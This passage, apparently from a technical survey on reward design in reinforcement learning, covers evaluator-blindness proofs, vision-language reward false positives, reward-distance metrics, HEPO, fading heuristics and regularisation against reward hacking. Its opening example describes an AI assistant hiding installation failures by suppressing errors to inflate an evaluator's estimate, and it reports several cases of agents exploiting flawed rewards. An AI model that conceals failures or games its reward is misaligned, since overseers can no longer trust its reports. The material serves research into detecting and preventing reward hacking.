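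In one example, an AI assistant installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. The evaluator sees only a log. Installing the driver adds 1 to the reward, and successfully installing CUDA adds 10. A failed attempt subtracts 5, or 6 if the assistant hides the failure by suppressing error messages. Suppose the CUDA installation works half the time.

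If only the driver appears in the log, the assistant may have stopped after the driver, or it may have hidden a failure. Let q be the probability the evaluator assigns to a hidden failure.

| Assistant's policy | True return | Evaluator's estimate, q = 0.5 | Evaluator's estimate, q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA and log any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
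| Try CUDA and hide any error | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

A hidden failure has a true return of 1 − 5 − 1 = −5. With q = 0.5, the evaluator assigns the log a value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2, which is 3 too high. It makes this error in half the runs, so the average overestimation error is 1.5. Hiding failures then looks better than logging them, and training selects it. This happens whenever q is below 5 / (5 + r), where r is the extra return lost by hiding a failure. Here, that threshold is 0.83.

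An evaluator can be too suspicious. If the CUDA installation works only one time in ten, the assistant should stop after the driver, for a return of 1. But an evaluator with q = 0.9 still values the resulting log at −4.4. The assistant scores higher by attempting the installation and logging the likely failure, although this lowers the true return to −2.5.

Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, meaning that the agent gives up true return while reducing underestimation. Hiding errors is *deceptive inflation*, in which the agent raises the evaluator's estimate and the overestimation error together. They prove that at least one of these must occur if training selects a policy that looks best to the evaluator but isn't, while the truly best policy doesn't look best. The proof rests on the identity

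J_obs = J + average E⁺ − average E⁻

The selected policy has a higher J_obs but a lower J than the truly best policy, so its average overestimation must be larger, or its average underestimation smaller.

A learning algorithm can try to correct for the evaluator's limited view if it knows what the evaluator believes after seeing each log. Lang and colleagues tested this with simulated evaluators in four set-ups where standard training had failed. The correction produced the best policy in three of them, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the assistant still hid errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant would have hidden a failure, so neither the existing comparisons nor more feedback on the same logs can establish how much the evaluator values each version separately.

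### False positives from vision-language models

Vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, can make mistakes even when the image contains everything they need. In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023), agents trained only on rewards from such a model also improved on the true reward, and no reward hacking appeared within the training budget. Later studies, however, found frequent *false positives*, meaning rewards for tasks the agent had not completed.

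False positives can do more damage than missed successes. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) tested deliberately faulty rewards for following instructions. Agents that received false positives did worse than agents that received no instruction-following reward, which is equivalent to missing every success. One faulty reward ignored the order of the steps, and the agent trained with it got stuck repeating ineffective actions.

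In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to assemble a nut, using only a vision-language model to judge success. The reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. In another task, placing a can, the model reported success in 26.1 percent of clips in which the task was not yet complete.

To reduce such errors, they had a second model repeatedly rewrite the judge's instruction and tested each version on three expert demonstrations. They weighted avoiding false positives 100 times as heavily as recognising successes. In the can task, the false-positive rate fell to zero, but the share of successes the judge recognised also fell, from 100 to 68.8 percent. Robots trained with the rewritten instructions did better in simulation. When a real robot had to put a lid on a pot, the rewritten instruction worked about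 as well as a hand-defined success test.

The zero applies only to clips from the expert demonstrations, which don't include the tricks a learning robot might discover. Gumbsch and colleagues warn that the instructions could fit those demonstrations too closely to work well if the lighting or camera view changes later. Some of the instructions matched the judge's misperceptions, for example by calling a blue stick red.

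*VLAW* (2026) uses a simpler correction, accepting a run as successful only if the model gives "yes" a probability above 0.8. This substantially reduced false positives in a check of 40 hand-labelled runs. Training on robot data doesn't remove the problem either. Lee and colleagues found that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model built for robotics, scored some runs too high and others too low, and once gave a robot that had opened a drawer only 2 points out of 5.

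*CriticHack* shows how a false positive can spread while the robot is improving. The robot had to open the middle drawer, and a reward model called Robometer judged the camera images. The table compares training on Robometer's judgments with training on the simulator's own record of task completion. In the last row, Robometer judged images altered to show every object the instruction didn't mention in its starting position. All training took place in simulation, and the last two columns show how the policies did on a real robot.

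| Training reward | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, real robot | Wrong drawer, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer, altered images | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Before training, Robometer gave successful runs an average score of 0.64 and runs that opened the wrong drawer 0.61. The average over all runs was 0.32, because most failures achieved very little. Training tends to reinforce behaviour that scores above average, so both kinds of drawer opening became more frequent.

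Robometer rated runs that opened the middle drawer more highly even when the instruction named the upper one. It responded to the type of task but not to the drawer named. Another camera would probably not have helped, because the images already showed which drawer was open. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) examines a related weakness, in which paraphrasing the instruction changes the reward for the same robot run.

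### What more sensors, internal state and memory leave open

Additional sensors help when the observation lacks information, as the white lines did in the grasping task. But they may prevent deception only if fooling them takes a lot of work. Suppose the cleaning robot earns its reward only if every camera shows no dirt, and each camera takes one move to cover. With two cameras, covering both still gives a return of 9.0, compared with 3.9 for cleaning. Cleaning gives the higher return only once there are eleven cameras, and even eleven would be too few if the robot learned to cover several at once.

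In a game or simulator, the designer can compute the reward from the program's internal state instead. The corrected oracle check does this when it tests whether the agent is hallucinating. The altered images in *CriticHack* also depend on internal state, because the program must move objects back in a copy of the simulation and then render the images again. In a second task, stacking a cube of a particular colour, training on Robometer's ordinary scores raised the share of runs that stacked the wrong cube from 20 to 69 percent. With the altered images, that share fell to zero and success rose from 19 to 82 percent. A simpler rule, giving no reward if any other object moved, failed in the drawer task because successful robots often nudged the other drawers.

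Training directly on a physical robot offers no such record of the true state. Even in a game, the designer has to choose the right part of the state. Dharna and colleagues describe a Minecraft agent that received a reward when an item appeared in its inventory. The agent got the reward by clicking on a recipe and closing the inventory at the right moment, which made a useless item appear without being crafted. The game did not register this as crafting, so a reward based on crafting events would have avoided the problem.

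A heuristic with access to past observations and actions could detect that the room was dirty one move ago and that the robot hasn't cleaned since. Everitt and colleagues show that a reward based on the full history can in principle always avoid tampering, provided some fixed policy reliably completes the task. The reward has to stop once the agent departs from that policy. But a designer who knew the policy well enough to write this reward could usually program the policy directly. A more useful reward would have to detect success by many routes, and access to the history doesn't guarantee that. Whidden's novelty reward stored past screens, but the animations still earned reward because their combinations kept changing.

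Everitt and colleagues also discuss computing the reward from the agent's own estimate of the state, an idea they credit to Hibbard. A robot that remembers the dirt would still estimate that the room is dirty after covering its camera, so covering it wouldn't increase the reward. But the reward function has to interpret that estimate correctly. One version of the agent's model might represent 90 percent confidence that the room is clean as (0.9, 0.1), and a later version as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that didn't change with the model would encourage the opposite behaviour.

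The estimate also has to stay accurate. If the agent's model learns only by predicting future observations, training pushes it to track the dirt only if some later observation could reveal it. If the camera is the robot's only source of information and the cloth never comes off, the model can predict every future image perfectly without representing whether the room is clean.

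## How can a designer tell that a heuristic is misleading the agent?

A designer can find many faults in a heuristic before training by writing down a few complete episodes, or *trajectories*, ranking them from best to worst, and calculating the return of each. If a worse trajectory has a higher return than a better one, an agent that learns well will choose the worse one. In the five-square corridor, this check would have ruled out the coin counter, which rewards shuttling for coins more than reaching the door. Counting scoreboard traps tests a heuristic only on single positions. Comparing whole trajectories also shows how rewards add up, so it can reveal loops and delays that increase the return.

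### Sanity checks on a written reward

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) presents eight checks for reward functions and applies them to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, ten of them in detail. A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a fault, while failing one of the others is only a warning.

| Sign of trouble | What they found in the driving papers |
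|---|---|
| The reward encourages a way of acting, not an outcome, without a safe method such as a potential | 13 of 19 papers |
| People agree that one trajectory is better, but it earns less | 7 of 9 rewards |
| The reward makes too much risk worthwhile | All 9 rewards |
| Trained agents keep doing something undesirable that earns reward | One car always kept to the middle of the track |
| The reward leaves out an outcome that matters | No count |
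| Two terms measure the same outcome | No count |
| The designer adjusted the reward until agents did well | All 8 papers whose authors described their process |
| The paper omits the full reward, the discount factor, the ending conditions or the length of a time step | 9 of 10 papers |

The second check compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine rewards gave the car that crashed a higher return.

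The risk check uses three trajectories: a safe default B, a gamble that fails A, and the same gamble when it succeeds C. The designer solves for the probability of success p at which gambling and playing safe have equal returns:

G(B) = p × G(C) + (1 − p) × G(A)

Suppose parking returns 0, a successful trip 10 and a crash −50. Then p is 5/6, so driving beats parking as long as the car crashes on fewer than one trip in six. To lower that limit to one trip in 10,000, the designer would have to set the crash reward to about −100,000. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, driving beat parking until crashes were about 2,000 times as frequent as in Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from a racing game, where road safety is the wrong standard. In a video game, the three trajectories could be finishing a level at once, running out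 of time while collecting more points, and collecting the points and then finishing.

A heavy crash penalty might teach an untrained agent never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a competent policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves.

All this depends on someone thinking of the right trajectories. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive method for validating driving rewards, and describes it as impractical to check by hand whether a reward encourages bad behaviour in such a complex domain.

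### A number for agreement with the designer

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn the comparison into a single number, the *trajectory alignment coefficient*. A person says which trajectory in each pair is better, a program ranks the same pairs by return, and

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that are in the same order under the reward and the person's judgement, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X₀ counts pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y₀ counts pairs that tie only in the person's judgement. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete reversal.

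If the driving example also includes a car that completes 90 percent of its trips and crashes on the rest, that car's average return is 4. It ranks above the parked car, although most people would rather stay parked. The other five pairs are in the right order, so σ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

The coefficient can be computed without knowing the true reward. In tasks that never end, adding a potential-based shaping term to the reward doesn't change the coefficient, provided the trajectories in each pair start from the same distribution of states. However, it counts every pair equally, no matter how serious the mistake. Twelve trajectories make 66 pairs, so a reward that puts one pair in the wrong order still scores 0.97, even if the mistake is to rank a crash above staying parked.

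The sample also has to include the behaviour that goes wrong. Muslimani and colleagues suggest collecting trajectories from agents partly trained on different rewards, to get varied behaviour. In their test on a 4 × 4 grid, coefficients from 12 such trajectories correlated highly with those from 1,200, but an agent in a larger game may discover an exploit unlike anything in the sample.

Eleven practitioners then chose between pairs of rewards for this grid, a version of the food-and-water task that Singh and colleagues used. They chose the reward that trained better agents 65 percent of the time when they saw only the rewards, and 93 percent of the time when they also saw the coefficient. Their rating of the workload fell from 3.2 to 2.0 on a seven-point scale with the coefficient. The "expert" ranking behind the coefficient came from the true objective, so the result applies to designers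 whose rankings are already right.

A follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), used real human preferences and a harder task. Eleven practitioners set the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. All saw 15 pairs of clips, the expert's choices and the returns under their current weights. Six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad in 63 percent of attempts, compared with 20 percent for the other five. The standard errors were 18 and 20 points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Setting the weights was still slow, taking an average of 44 adjustments with the coefficient and 50 without it.

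### Measuring the distance to a true reward

Sometimes the designer has a true reward that is too sparse to train on. In that case, a program can compare the heuristic reward with it directly, but subtracting one from the other would be misleading, since doubling every reward changes all the numbers without changing how policies rank. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that avoids this. It first converts each reward to a standard form:

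C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

The capital letters in the average stand for states and actions drawn at random. If R contains a potential, the averaged terms contain the same potential with the opposite sign, so it cancels. With ρ as the correlation between the two standard forms over a sample of moves, the distance is

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The EPIC distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites. EPIC cancels potentials and, because it uses correlation, also ignores positive rescaling and constant shifts. Ignoring constants is safe in a task that never ends, which is the case Gleave and colleagues analyse. Constants matter in a game that the agent can prolong, so the comparison must also include steps after the game ends, with a reward of zero.

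The guarantee concerns an agent that follows the best policy for the heuristic. Its loss of true return is at most

16 K ‖R‖₂ D / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖₂ is the overall size of the true reward. K is at least 1, and it is larger if the sample under-represents moves that the best policies make. With γ = 0.99, the factor in front of ‖R‖₂ is at least 1,600 × D, so even a distance of 0.01 permits a loss of 16 times ‖R‖₂. For learned rewards there is a further problem, which *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out: EPIC may evaluate them on moves unlike their training data, where their values are inaccurate.

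Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, argue for measuring the loss against the range of returns that policies can achieve. By that standard, a small EPIC distance guarantees little, because ‖R‖₂ can be huge when the achievable range is tiny. Their STARC metrics also cancel differences in how a reward is divided among the possible results of a move. If a move succeeds half the time, giving 2 for success and 0 for failure is equivalent to giving 1 either way, but EPIC can treat the two as different.

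The STARC distance between two rewards is zero exactly when they rank all policies identically. Otherwise, it gives upper and lower bounds, up to constant factors, on the worst-case loss from optimizing one reward in place of the other. On 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small tasks, the distance correlated at 0.86 with the actual loss, compared with 0.78 for EPIC. In larger tasks the distance has to be estimated, and the estimates can be poor. For a simulated arm, the estimated distance between a reward and the same reward with potential-based shaping added was about 0.9, although the true distance is zero. The estimates still put the alternative rewards in the expected order.

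A large STARC distance means that there are two policies for which choosing by the heuristic loses a lot, but training may never reach them, so the heuristic may do no harm. Neither distance predicts how fast an agent will learn, because potentials can speed up or slow down learning but don't affect either distance.

### Two curves and a breakdown

The usual test is to train an agent and watch it play. Gleave and colleagues explain that this can mislead because the agent may play badly after failing to learn from a good reward, or play well on a bad one. For example, suppose the designer prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, and nothing looks wrong until a change in the game makes A unreachable and the agent goes to C instead of B.

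Recording the true objective separately from the heuristic return helps a designer tell whether poor results come from incomplete learning or from the heuristic. If both are low, the agent hasn't learned yet. If the heuristic return is high but the true result is poor, the heuristic is at fault. Most of the driving papers that Knox and colleagues examined for shaping compared agents by measures other than return, which made the two causes hard to separate.

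In the invented log below, an agent explores a dungeon and earns reward for reaching new squares, killing monsters and regaining health. The designer wants the agent to reach the exit, and at each checkpoint tests it on 200 games that aren't used for training.

| Training steps | New squares | Monsters | Healing | Total reward | Reached the exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 4% |
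| 2 million | 2.1 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 4.1 | 23% |
| 3 million | 2.8 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 5.9 | 41% |
| 4 million | 2.9 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 7.9 | 38% |
| 5 million | 2.3 | 2.5 | 6.4 | 11.2 | 19% |
| 6 million | 1.6 | 2.3 | 11.8 | 15.7 | 6% |

The total reward rises at every checkpoint, so a designer who logged only the total would see steady progress. At four million steps, the share of games in which the agent reaches the exit has fallen by 3 points, which could easily be chance because the standard error of that difference is about 5 points. But the healing term has nearly tripled, so the designer can see the problem in the reward breakdown before it is clear in the exit rate. By five million steps, the drop in the exit rate is far too large to be chance, and healing supplies more than half the reward. The designer would stop the run and go back to the agent from three million steps.

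To confirm the cause, the designer can use a test that Knox and colleagues describe. The designer takes an episode in which the agent lets monsters wound it and then heals, changes it just enough to remove that behaviour, and calculates the return of both versions. If the original has the higher return, the reward probably contains a loophole. Counting specific kinds of failure also helps, because a rising success rate can hide them, as with the robot and the wrong drawer.

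### Tuning by trial and error

Designers usually respond to a bad run by adjusting the reward and training again. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 experts, 92 percent of whom had designed their latest reward this way. This can overfit the reward to one algorithm and its settings, so that it does worse with others.

Booth and colleagues tested this on the food-and-water grid, where a reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. They ranked 5,196 rewards by how long the agent stayed fed while training with a discount factor of 0.99, then again with 0.8. The rank correlation between the two lists was 0.07, so a reward's rank in one barely predicted its rank in the other. Among 107 rewards tested with four algorithms, the correlations ran from −0.08 to 0.25. One reward kept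 the agent fed for an average of about 139,000 steps over training with the DDQN algorithm, but only about 15,000 with A2C.

They also gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had overfitted, meaning that with at least one of three standard algorithms, a reward they had discarded did clearly better than the one they submitted. The threshold was low, an average of four extra fed steps per 200-step game, but some differences were much larger. One participant discarded a reward that produced 138,092 fed steps with DDQN in favor of one that produced 1,031.

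More seriously, 16 of the 30 submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong in at least some layouts, mainly because they scored each state by how good it seemed without considering how the scores would add up. One participant gave 1 for being fed and not thirsty, 0.3 for hungry and not thirsty, −0.35 for fed and thirsty, and −1 for hungry and thirsty. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, because an agent that leaves for the food becomes thirsty after ten steps on average and then loses reward on every step back.

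Retraining the agent with a second algorithm can reveal that the reward was overfitted to the first. A designer can also solve a small version of the game exactly, as Booth and colleagues did, to find which policy the reward makes optimal. That version should include the difficult layouts.

### Diagnosing rewards written by a language model

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* automates this cycle. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, writes the reward as code, and an agent trains on it for 500 episodes. A program then sends the results and any warnings back to the model, which can revise the code up to three times.

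The most damaging fault was *reward flooding*, in which small rewards for routine actions outweigh the reward for success. In one puzzle where the agent must fetch a key and open a door, the code gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent walked in circles and solved the puzzle about 5 percent of the time. Other code used the game's interface incorrectly, for example by mixing up the numbers that stand for actions. Occasionally the added rewards were too small to matter.

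The program warns of possible reward hacking if the average reward is above 0.5 while the success rate is below 20 percent. If the average reward and the success rate are both below 0.1, it warns that the added reward may be too weak. A third warning, for stalled progress, requires more than 1,000 episodes, so it could not appear in these short trials.

The table shows success rates in two key-and-door puzzles, averaged over about ten runs each.

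| Reward | DoorKey 8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | 2.3% | 11.7% |
| Written by a person | 100.0% | 29.2% |
| Language model, first attempt | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Revised using the results alone | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Revised using results and a fixed list of common faults | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Revised using results, the list and the warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

Much of the gain seems to come from the list of faults, and the further improvement from the warnings could be due to chance. In a fairer test, three language models received the list and a full description of the interface before their first attempt. Revision then changed the success rate by between −5.6 and +15.7 percentage points, and none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

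The warnings can also hurt performance. In a small test with three runs per setting, removing the reward-hacking warning raised success in KeyCorridor from 71 to 100 percent. The clearest failure came in simulated running tasks, which have no success condition. The program recorded a success rate of zero and average rewards of around 2,000, so it reported reward hacking every time, and the language model deleted useful parts of the reward. In one of these tasks, an agent trained on the simulator's ordinary reward for the same total number of episodes got a return of 882, compared with 525 after the revisions.

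### When there is no true score

Without a true score, a designer can still rank trajectories, calculate the return of suspected loops and log each term of the heuristic. People can also watch the agent and judge whether it did the task, but this works only if success is visible. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared the benchmark's score with ratings of task completion that two of its authors gave after watching videos of trained agents. The correlation was 0.78 for simple robot-arm tasks, 0.36 for simulated care of a patient and 0.26 for a humanoid robot.

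Watching a video of the agent can miss problems such as excessive force. One robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch, but at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. The benchmark scores were also flawed. Nine of the 67 humanoid policies earned over 75 percent of the available reward, but the raters judged all nine unnatural. To check whether the training process was responsible, the researchers wrote simple policies by hand that hopped backwards or rocked in place, and these earned about as much reward as the trained ones. A designer can test any heuristic this way, by scripting a simple behavior that shouldn't score well and measuring its reward.

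If several reward models exist, Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping them by EPIC distance and trusting larger groups more, because different methods arrived at similar answers. Agreement is weak evidence if the models learned from the same data or the same labeller, since they may share its mistakes. Without some measurement of the true objective, a designer can't calculate how much the heuristic reduces performance or tell when in training the agent begins to get worse.

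## What reduces the harm from a flawed heuristic?

A designer who can measure the true objective can use it during training to limit the damage from a flawed heuristic, even if the objective is too sparse to train on alone. Otherwise, the designer can keep the agent away from situations where the heuristic is likely to be wrong, combine several heuristics cautiously, or keep correcting the heuristic as the agent changes.

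### HEPO: do at least as well as the heuristic alone

A designer who has both a true reward and a heuristic often trains on a weighted sum, J(π) + λH(π), where H is the expected return from the heuristic reward. If λ is too large, the agent exploits the heuristic, and if it is too small, the agent gets little guidance. Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, let training adjust the balance. Their method, HEPO (Heuristic-Enhanced Policy Optimization), aims to

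maximise J(π) + H(π), subject to J(π) ≥ J(π_H)

Here π_H is a second policy that learns from the heuristic alone. Each round of training has three steps:

1. Each policy plays half of the episodes.
2. Both policies learn from all the episodes. π_H learns from the heuristic reward, and π learns from (1 + α) × true reward + heuristic reward. Since half the moves came from the other policy, the update weights each move by how likely the learning policy was to choose it, relative to the policy that played it.
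3. The program estimates how much better π does than π_H on the true objective, and moves the multiplier α in the opposite direction: α ← α − η(J(π) − J(π_H)), but never below 0.

If π wins 30 percent of its games and π_H wins 50 percent, then with a step size η of 0.01, α rises by 0.002 per round, and the true reward counts for more. Once π is ahead, α falls again. HEPO needs no more episodes than ordinary training because the two policies share them, but the computer has to store and update both.

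Lee and colleagues tested HEPO on 29 simulated robot tasks, nine from the IsaacGym benchmark and 20 in which two robot hands handle objects. Each task had a true objective, such as distance travelled or success, and a carefully engineered heuristic. HEPO had the best overall results, with a 62 percent probability of beating training on the heuristic alone. The fixed sum with λ = 1 did slightly worse than the heuristic alone, and the true reward alone generally did worse than training with heuristics. Using the heuristic as a potential did not improve on the true reward alone. Lee and colleagues conclude that policy invariance rarely holds in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee faster learning.

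HEPO's advantage was larger with poor heuristics. Twelve graduate students with varying experience wrote rewards for a robot arm that has to open a cabinet. Two of them made a sign error that rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet. One group tried out its drafts with HEPO and the other with ordinary training, and Lee and colleagues then trained agents on all 12 final rewards with both methods. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is an agent trained on the benchmark's own heuristic, HEPO scored 0.94 and training on the students' heuristics alone scored 0.44. HEPO did clearly better on nine of the 12 rewards. The quality of the heuristic still mattered, since rewards that worked better with one method also tended to work better with the other (a correlation of 0.9). The experiment covered only one task.

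HEPO's constraint also demands little when the heuristic policy earns little true reward. In the five-square corridor, suppose the true reward is 1 for reaching the door and the heuristic reward is 1 per coin. The heuristic policy shuttles back and forth for coins and never wins, so J(π_H) is 0 and every policy meets the constraint. Without discounting, shuttling gives π a total reward of 10, while collecting eight coins and then leaving gives 9, so the best policy under HEPO's objective never wins either. It would leave for the door if α were above 1, but α rises only when π earns less true reward than π_H.

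### Fading the heuristic out

If an agent needs the heuristic mainly to get started, the designer can reduce its weight over the course of training until only the true reward remains. (The hybrid rewards in Freeciv instead switch partway through each game.) Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, did this with simulated bodies that wrestled or played penalty shoot-outs. The winner of a match received 1,000 points and the loser −1,000, but an agent that can't yet stand or walk has almost no chance of winning. The reward therefore started out dense, for things like standing and moving forward:

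reward = α × dense reward + (1 − α) × match result

The dense reward's weight α fell steadily from 1 to 0, typically over the first 10 to 15 percent of training. The resulting agents clearly beat agents that received both the dense reward and the match result throughout. Without fading, wrestlers learned only to stand and move to the centre of the ring, which the dense reward encouraged. Kickers learned to carry the ball towards the goal, and a defender trained with fading could easily stop them.

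*Emergent collective intelligence from massive-agent cooperation and competition* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) compared several sequences of rewards in Lux, a strategy game in which the team with more city tiles at the end wins. The dense reward was for gaining workers, city tiles, research points and fuel. An intermediate reward, given only at the end of the game, was the square root of the difference in city tiles, positive for the winner and negative for the loser. The table gives approximate win rates against the program that had won a public Lux competition.

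| Rewards, in order | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Win or loss only | 0% |
| Dense reward only | 50% |
| Dense reward, then win or loss | 70% |
| Dense reward, then final margin | 85% |
| Dense reward, then final margin, then win or loss | Over 90% |

The agents needed the dense reward at first, but it later limited them. Even switching abruptly to the game result as the reward worked better than keeping the dense reward. The intermediate stage helped further, though this may be because the margin is an informative reward rather than because the change was more gradual.

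Designers still fade out heuristic rewards. *PhysEDA* (2026), which trains agents to lay out electronic circuits, multiplies a potential-based reward by a weight of (1 + cos(πt/T)) / 2, where t is the current training step and T is the length of the fade. The weight is 85 percent a quarter of the way through and 15 percent at three quarters, compared with 75 and 25 percent for a linear fade. This is meant to keep the heuristic strong during early exploration and avoid an abrupt end. *AtomicRL* (2026) linearly fades a progress reward in long robot tasks. It gives no progress reward on an episode's last step. Grześ showed that this omission can change the best policy, but fading the weight to zero eventually removes the problem.

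The evidence against fading comes from the HEPO experiments, which tested the method of Cheng and colleagues. This method also reduces the heuristic's influence during training. It did better than the true reward alone but did not beat the heuristic alone on the 29 tasks, and it scored 0.00 with the students' rewards. The test may be unfair because it used the benchmark's step-by-step reward instead of the estimate of future return that Cheng and colleagues use.

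These results probably differ because of how often the agent earns the true reward by the time the heuristic fades. When two similar agents play each other, one usually wins, so the result soon becomes a useful signal. A robot hand that almost never completes its task has little to learn from once the heuristic is gone.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

A designer who can't measure the true objective may still have a policy that behaves acceptably, such as one that imitates human players. *Correlated Proxies* uses such a policy as a reference, because a heuristic usually works well for the kind of behaviour its designer had in mind. In one of the paper's examples, a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers. The designer wants short journeys but rewards average speed, and the two are correlated in ordinary driving. An agent trained on speed, however, blocks the on-ramps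 with its cars, so traffic on the motorway moves freely while the cars stuck on the ramps wait indefinitely. Human drivers almost never block a ramp this way, so ordinary driving would not have revealed the flaw.

The remedy is to penalise the agent for spending time in situations that the trusted policy rarely reaches. Let μ(s, a) be the discounted share of time a policy spends in state s taking action a. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence measures how far the new policy has moved:

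χ² = average of ( μ_new(s, a) / μ_trusted(s, a) − 1 ) over the new policy's visits

Let r be the correlation between the heuristic reward and the true reward under the trusted policy, and σ the standard deviation of the heuristic reward there. The paper proves that the new policy has a higher true return than the trusted one if

gain in average heuristic reward > σ × √(1 − r²) × √χ²

Suppose the new policy spends half its time in a situation where the trusted policy spends 1 percent, and otherwise behaves the same. Then χ² is about 24. To guarantee an improvement, the average heuristic reward has to rise by more than 3.9 standard deviations if r = 0.6, or more than 2.1 if r = 0.9. This condition has the same form as the early-stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues, with r as the cosine of the angle between the rewards. The condition doesn't apply if the new policy does anything that the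 trusted policy never does.

Designers who train language models usually penalise changes in action probabilities instead. But small changes in these probabilities can add up to a large change in outcomes over many steps. Suppose the trusted policy has a 0.1 percent chance per step of stopping a car for good, and training raises this to 2 percent. The action probabilities barely change, but the chance that the car stops within 200 steps rises from 18 to 98 percent. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the heuristic prioritised the cost of insulin, so the agent became slightly more likely to give slightly less insulin each time. The patient's typical blood glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent.

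The χ² divergence also penalises rare behaviour much more heavily than the KL divergence. In the example from Kwa and colleagues, a policy changes 1 percent of its answers to exploit a heavy-tailed reward, which gives a KL divergence of 0.15 but a χ² divergence of about 100,000.

A program can't calculate these visit frequencies directly in a large task, so it trains a second network to tell the two policies' visits apart and uses that network's output to estimate the ratio of the frequencies. The table shows the true reward in five tasks, where higher is better. In the pandemic task, the agent sets lockdown levels and the heuristic ignores political costs. In the chatbot task, the heuristic is a small reward model and the true objective is a larger one. In the tomato task, a robot also earns heuristic reward for standing where all the plants appear to be watered.

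| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Heuristic, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on action probabilities | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| χ² penalty on action probabilities | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| χ² penalty on visits to states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | Same as above | 9.17 |
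| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every agent ended up worse than the trusted policy. The penalty on visits prevented this in all the tasks. Agents trained with it achieved about 85 percent of the improvement from training on the true reward in the traffic and glucose tasks, but only about 11 percent in the pandemic task. An agent that stays close to a mediocre policy may be unable to reach a much better one.

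The figures are also somewhat optimistic because they use the penalty strength that gave each method the highest true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that a designer without the true reward can't choose the strength this way. Their method treats any function with a given correlation to the heuristic as a possible true reward, and trains the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of these functions. It guarantees an improvement under the same condition as before, with a lower bound at least as high.

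Their policies did better in the worst case and remained competitive on the true reward. They found that the original method had trained its second network too little, so agents still reached situations the trusted policy never visited. More training reduced this problem. They chose the assumed correlation by comparing worst-case results, but know of no principled way to find the best value.

### Pessimism over several heuristics

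A designer can also train several heuristics and combine their ratings cautiously, which helps if they make different mistakes. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models of each size for each of three language tasks. They produced each set of 25 by fine-tuning five pretrained models, which differed only in their random seed, five times each. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But on two of the tasks, models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best.

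Eisenstein and colleagues combined five models at a time using the mean, the median, the minimum, or the mean minus the standard deviation. An invented example shows why the rule matters:

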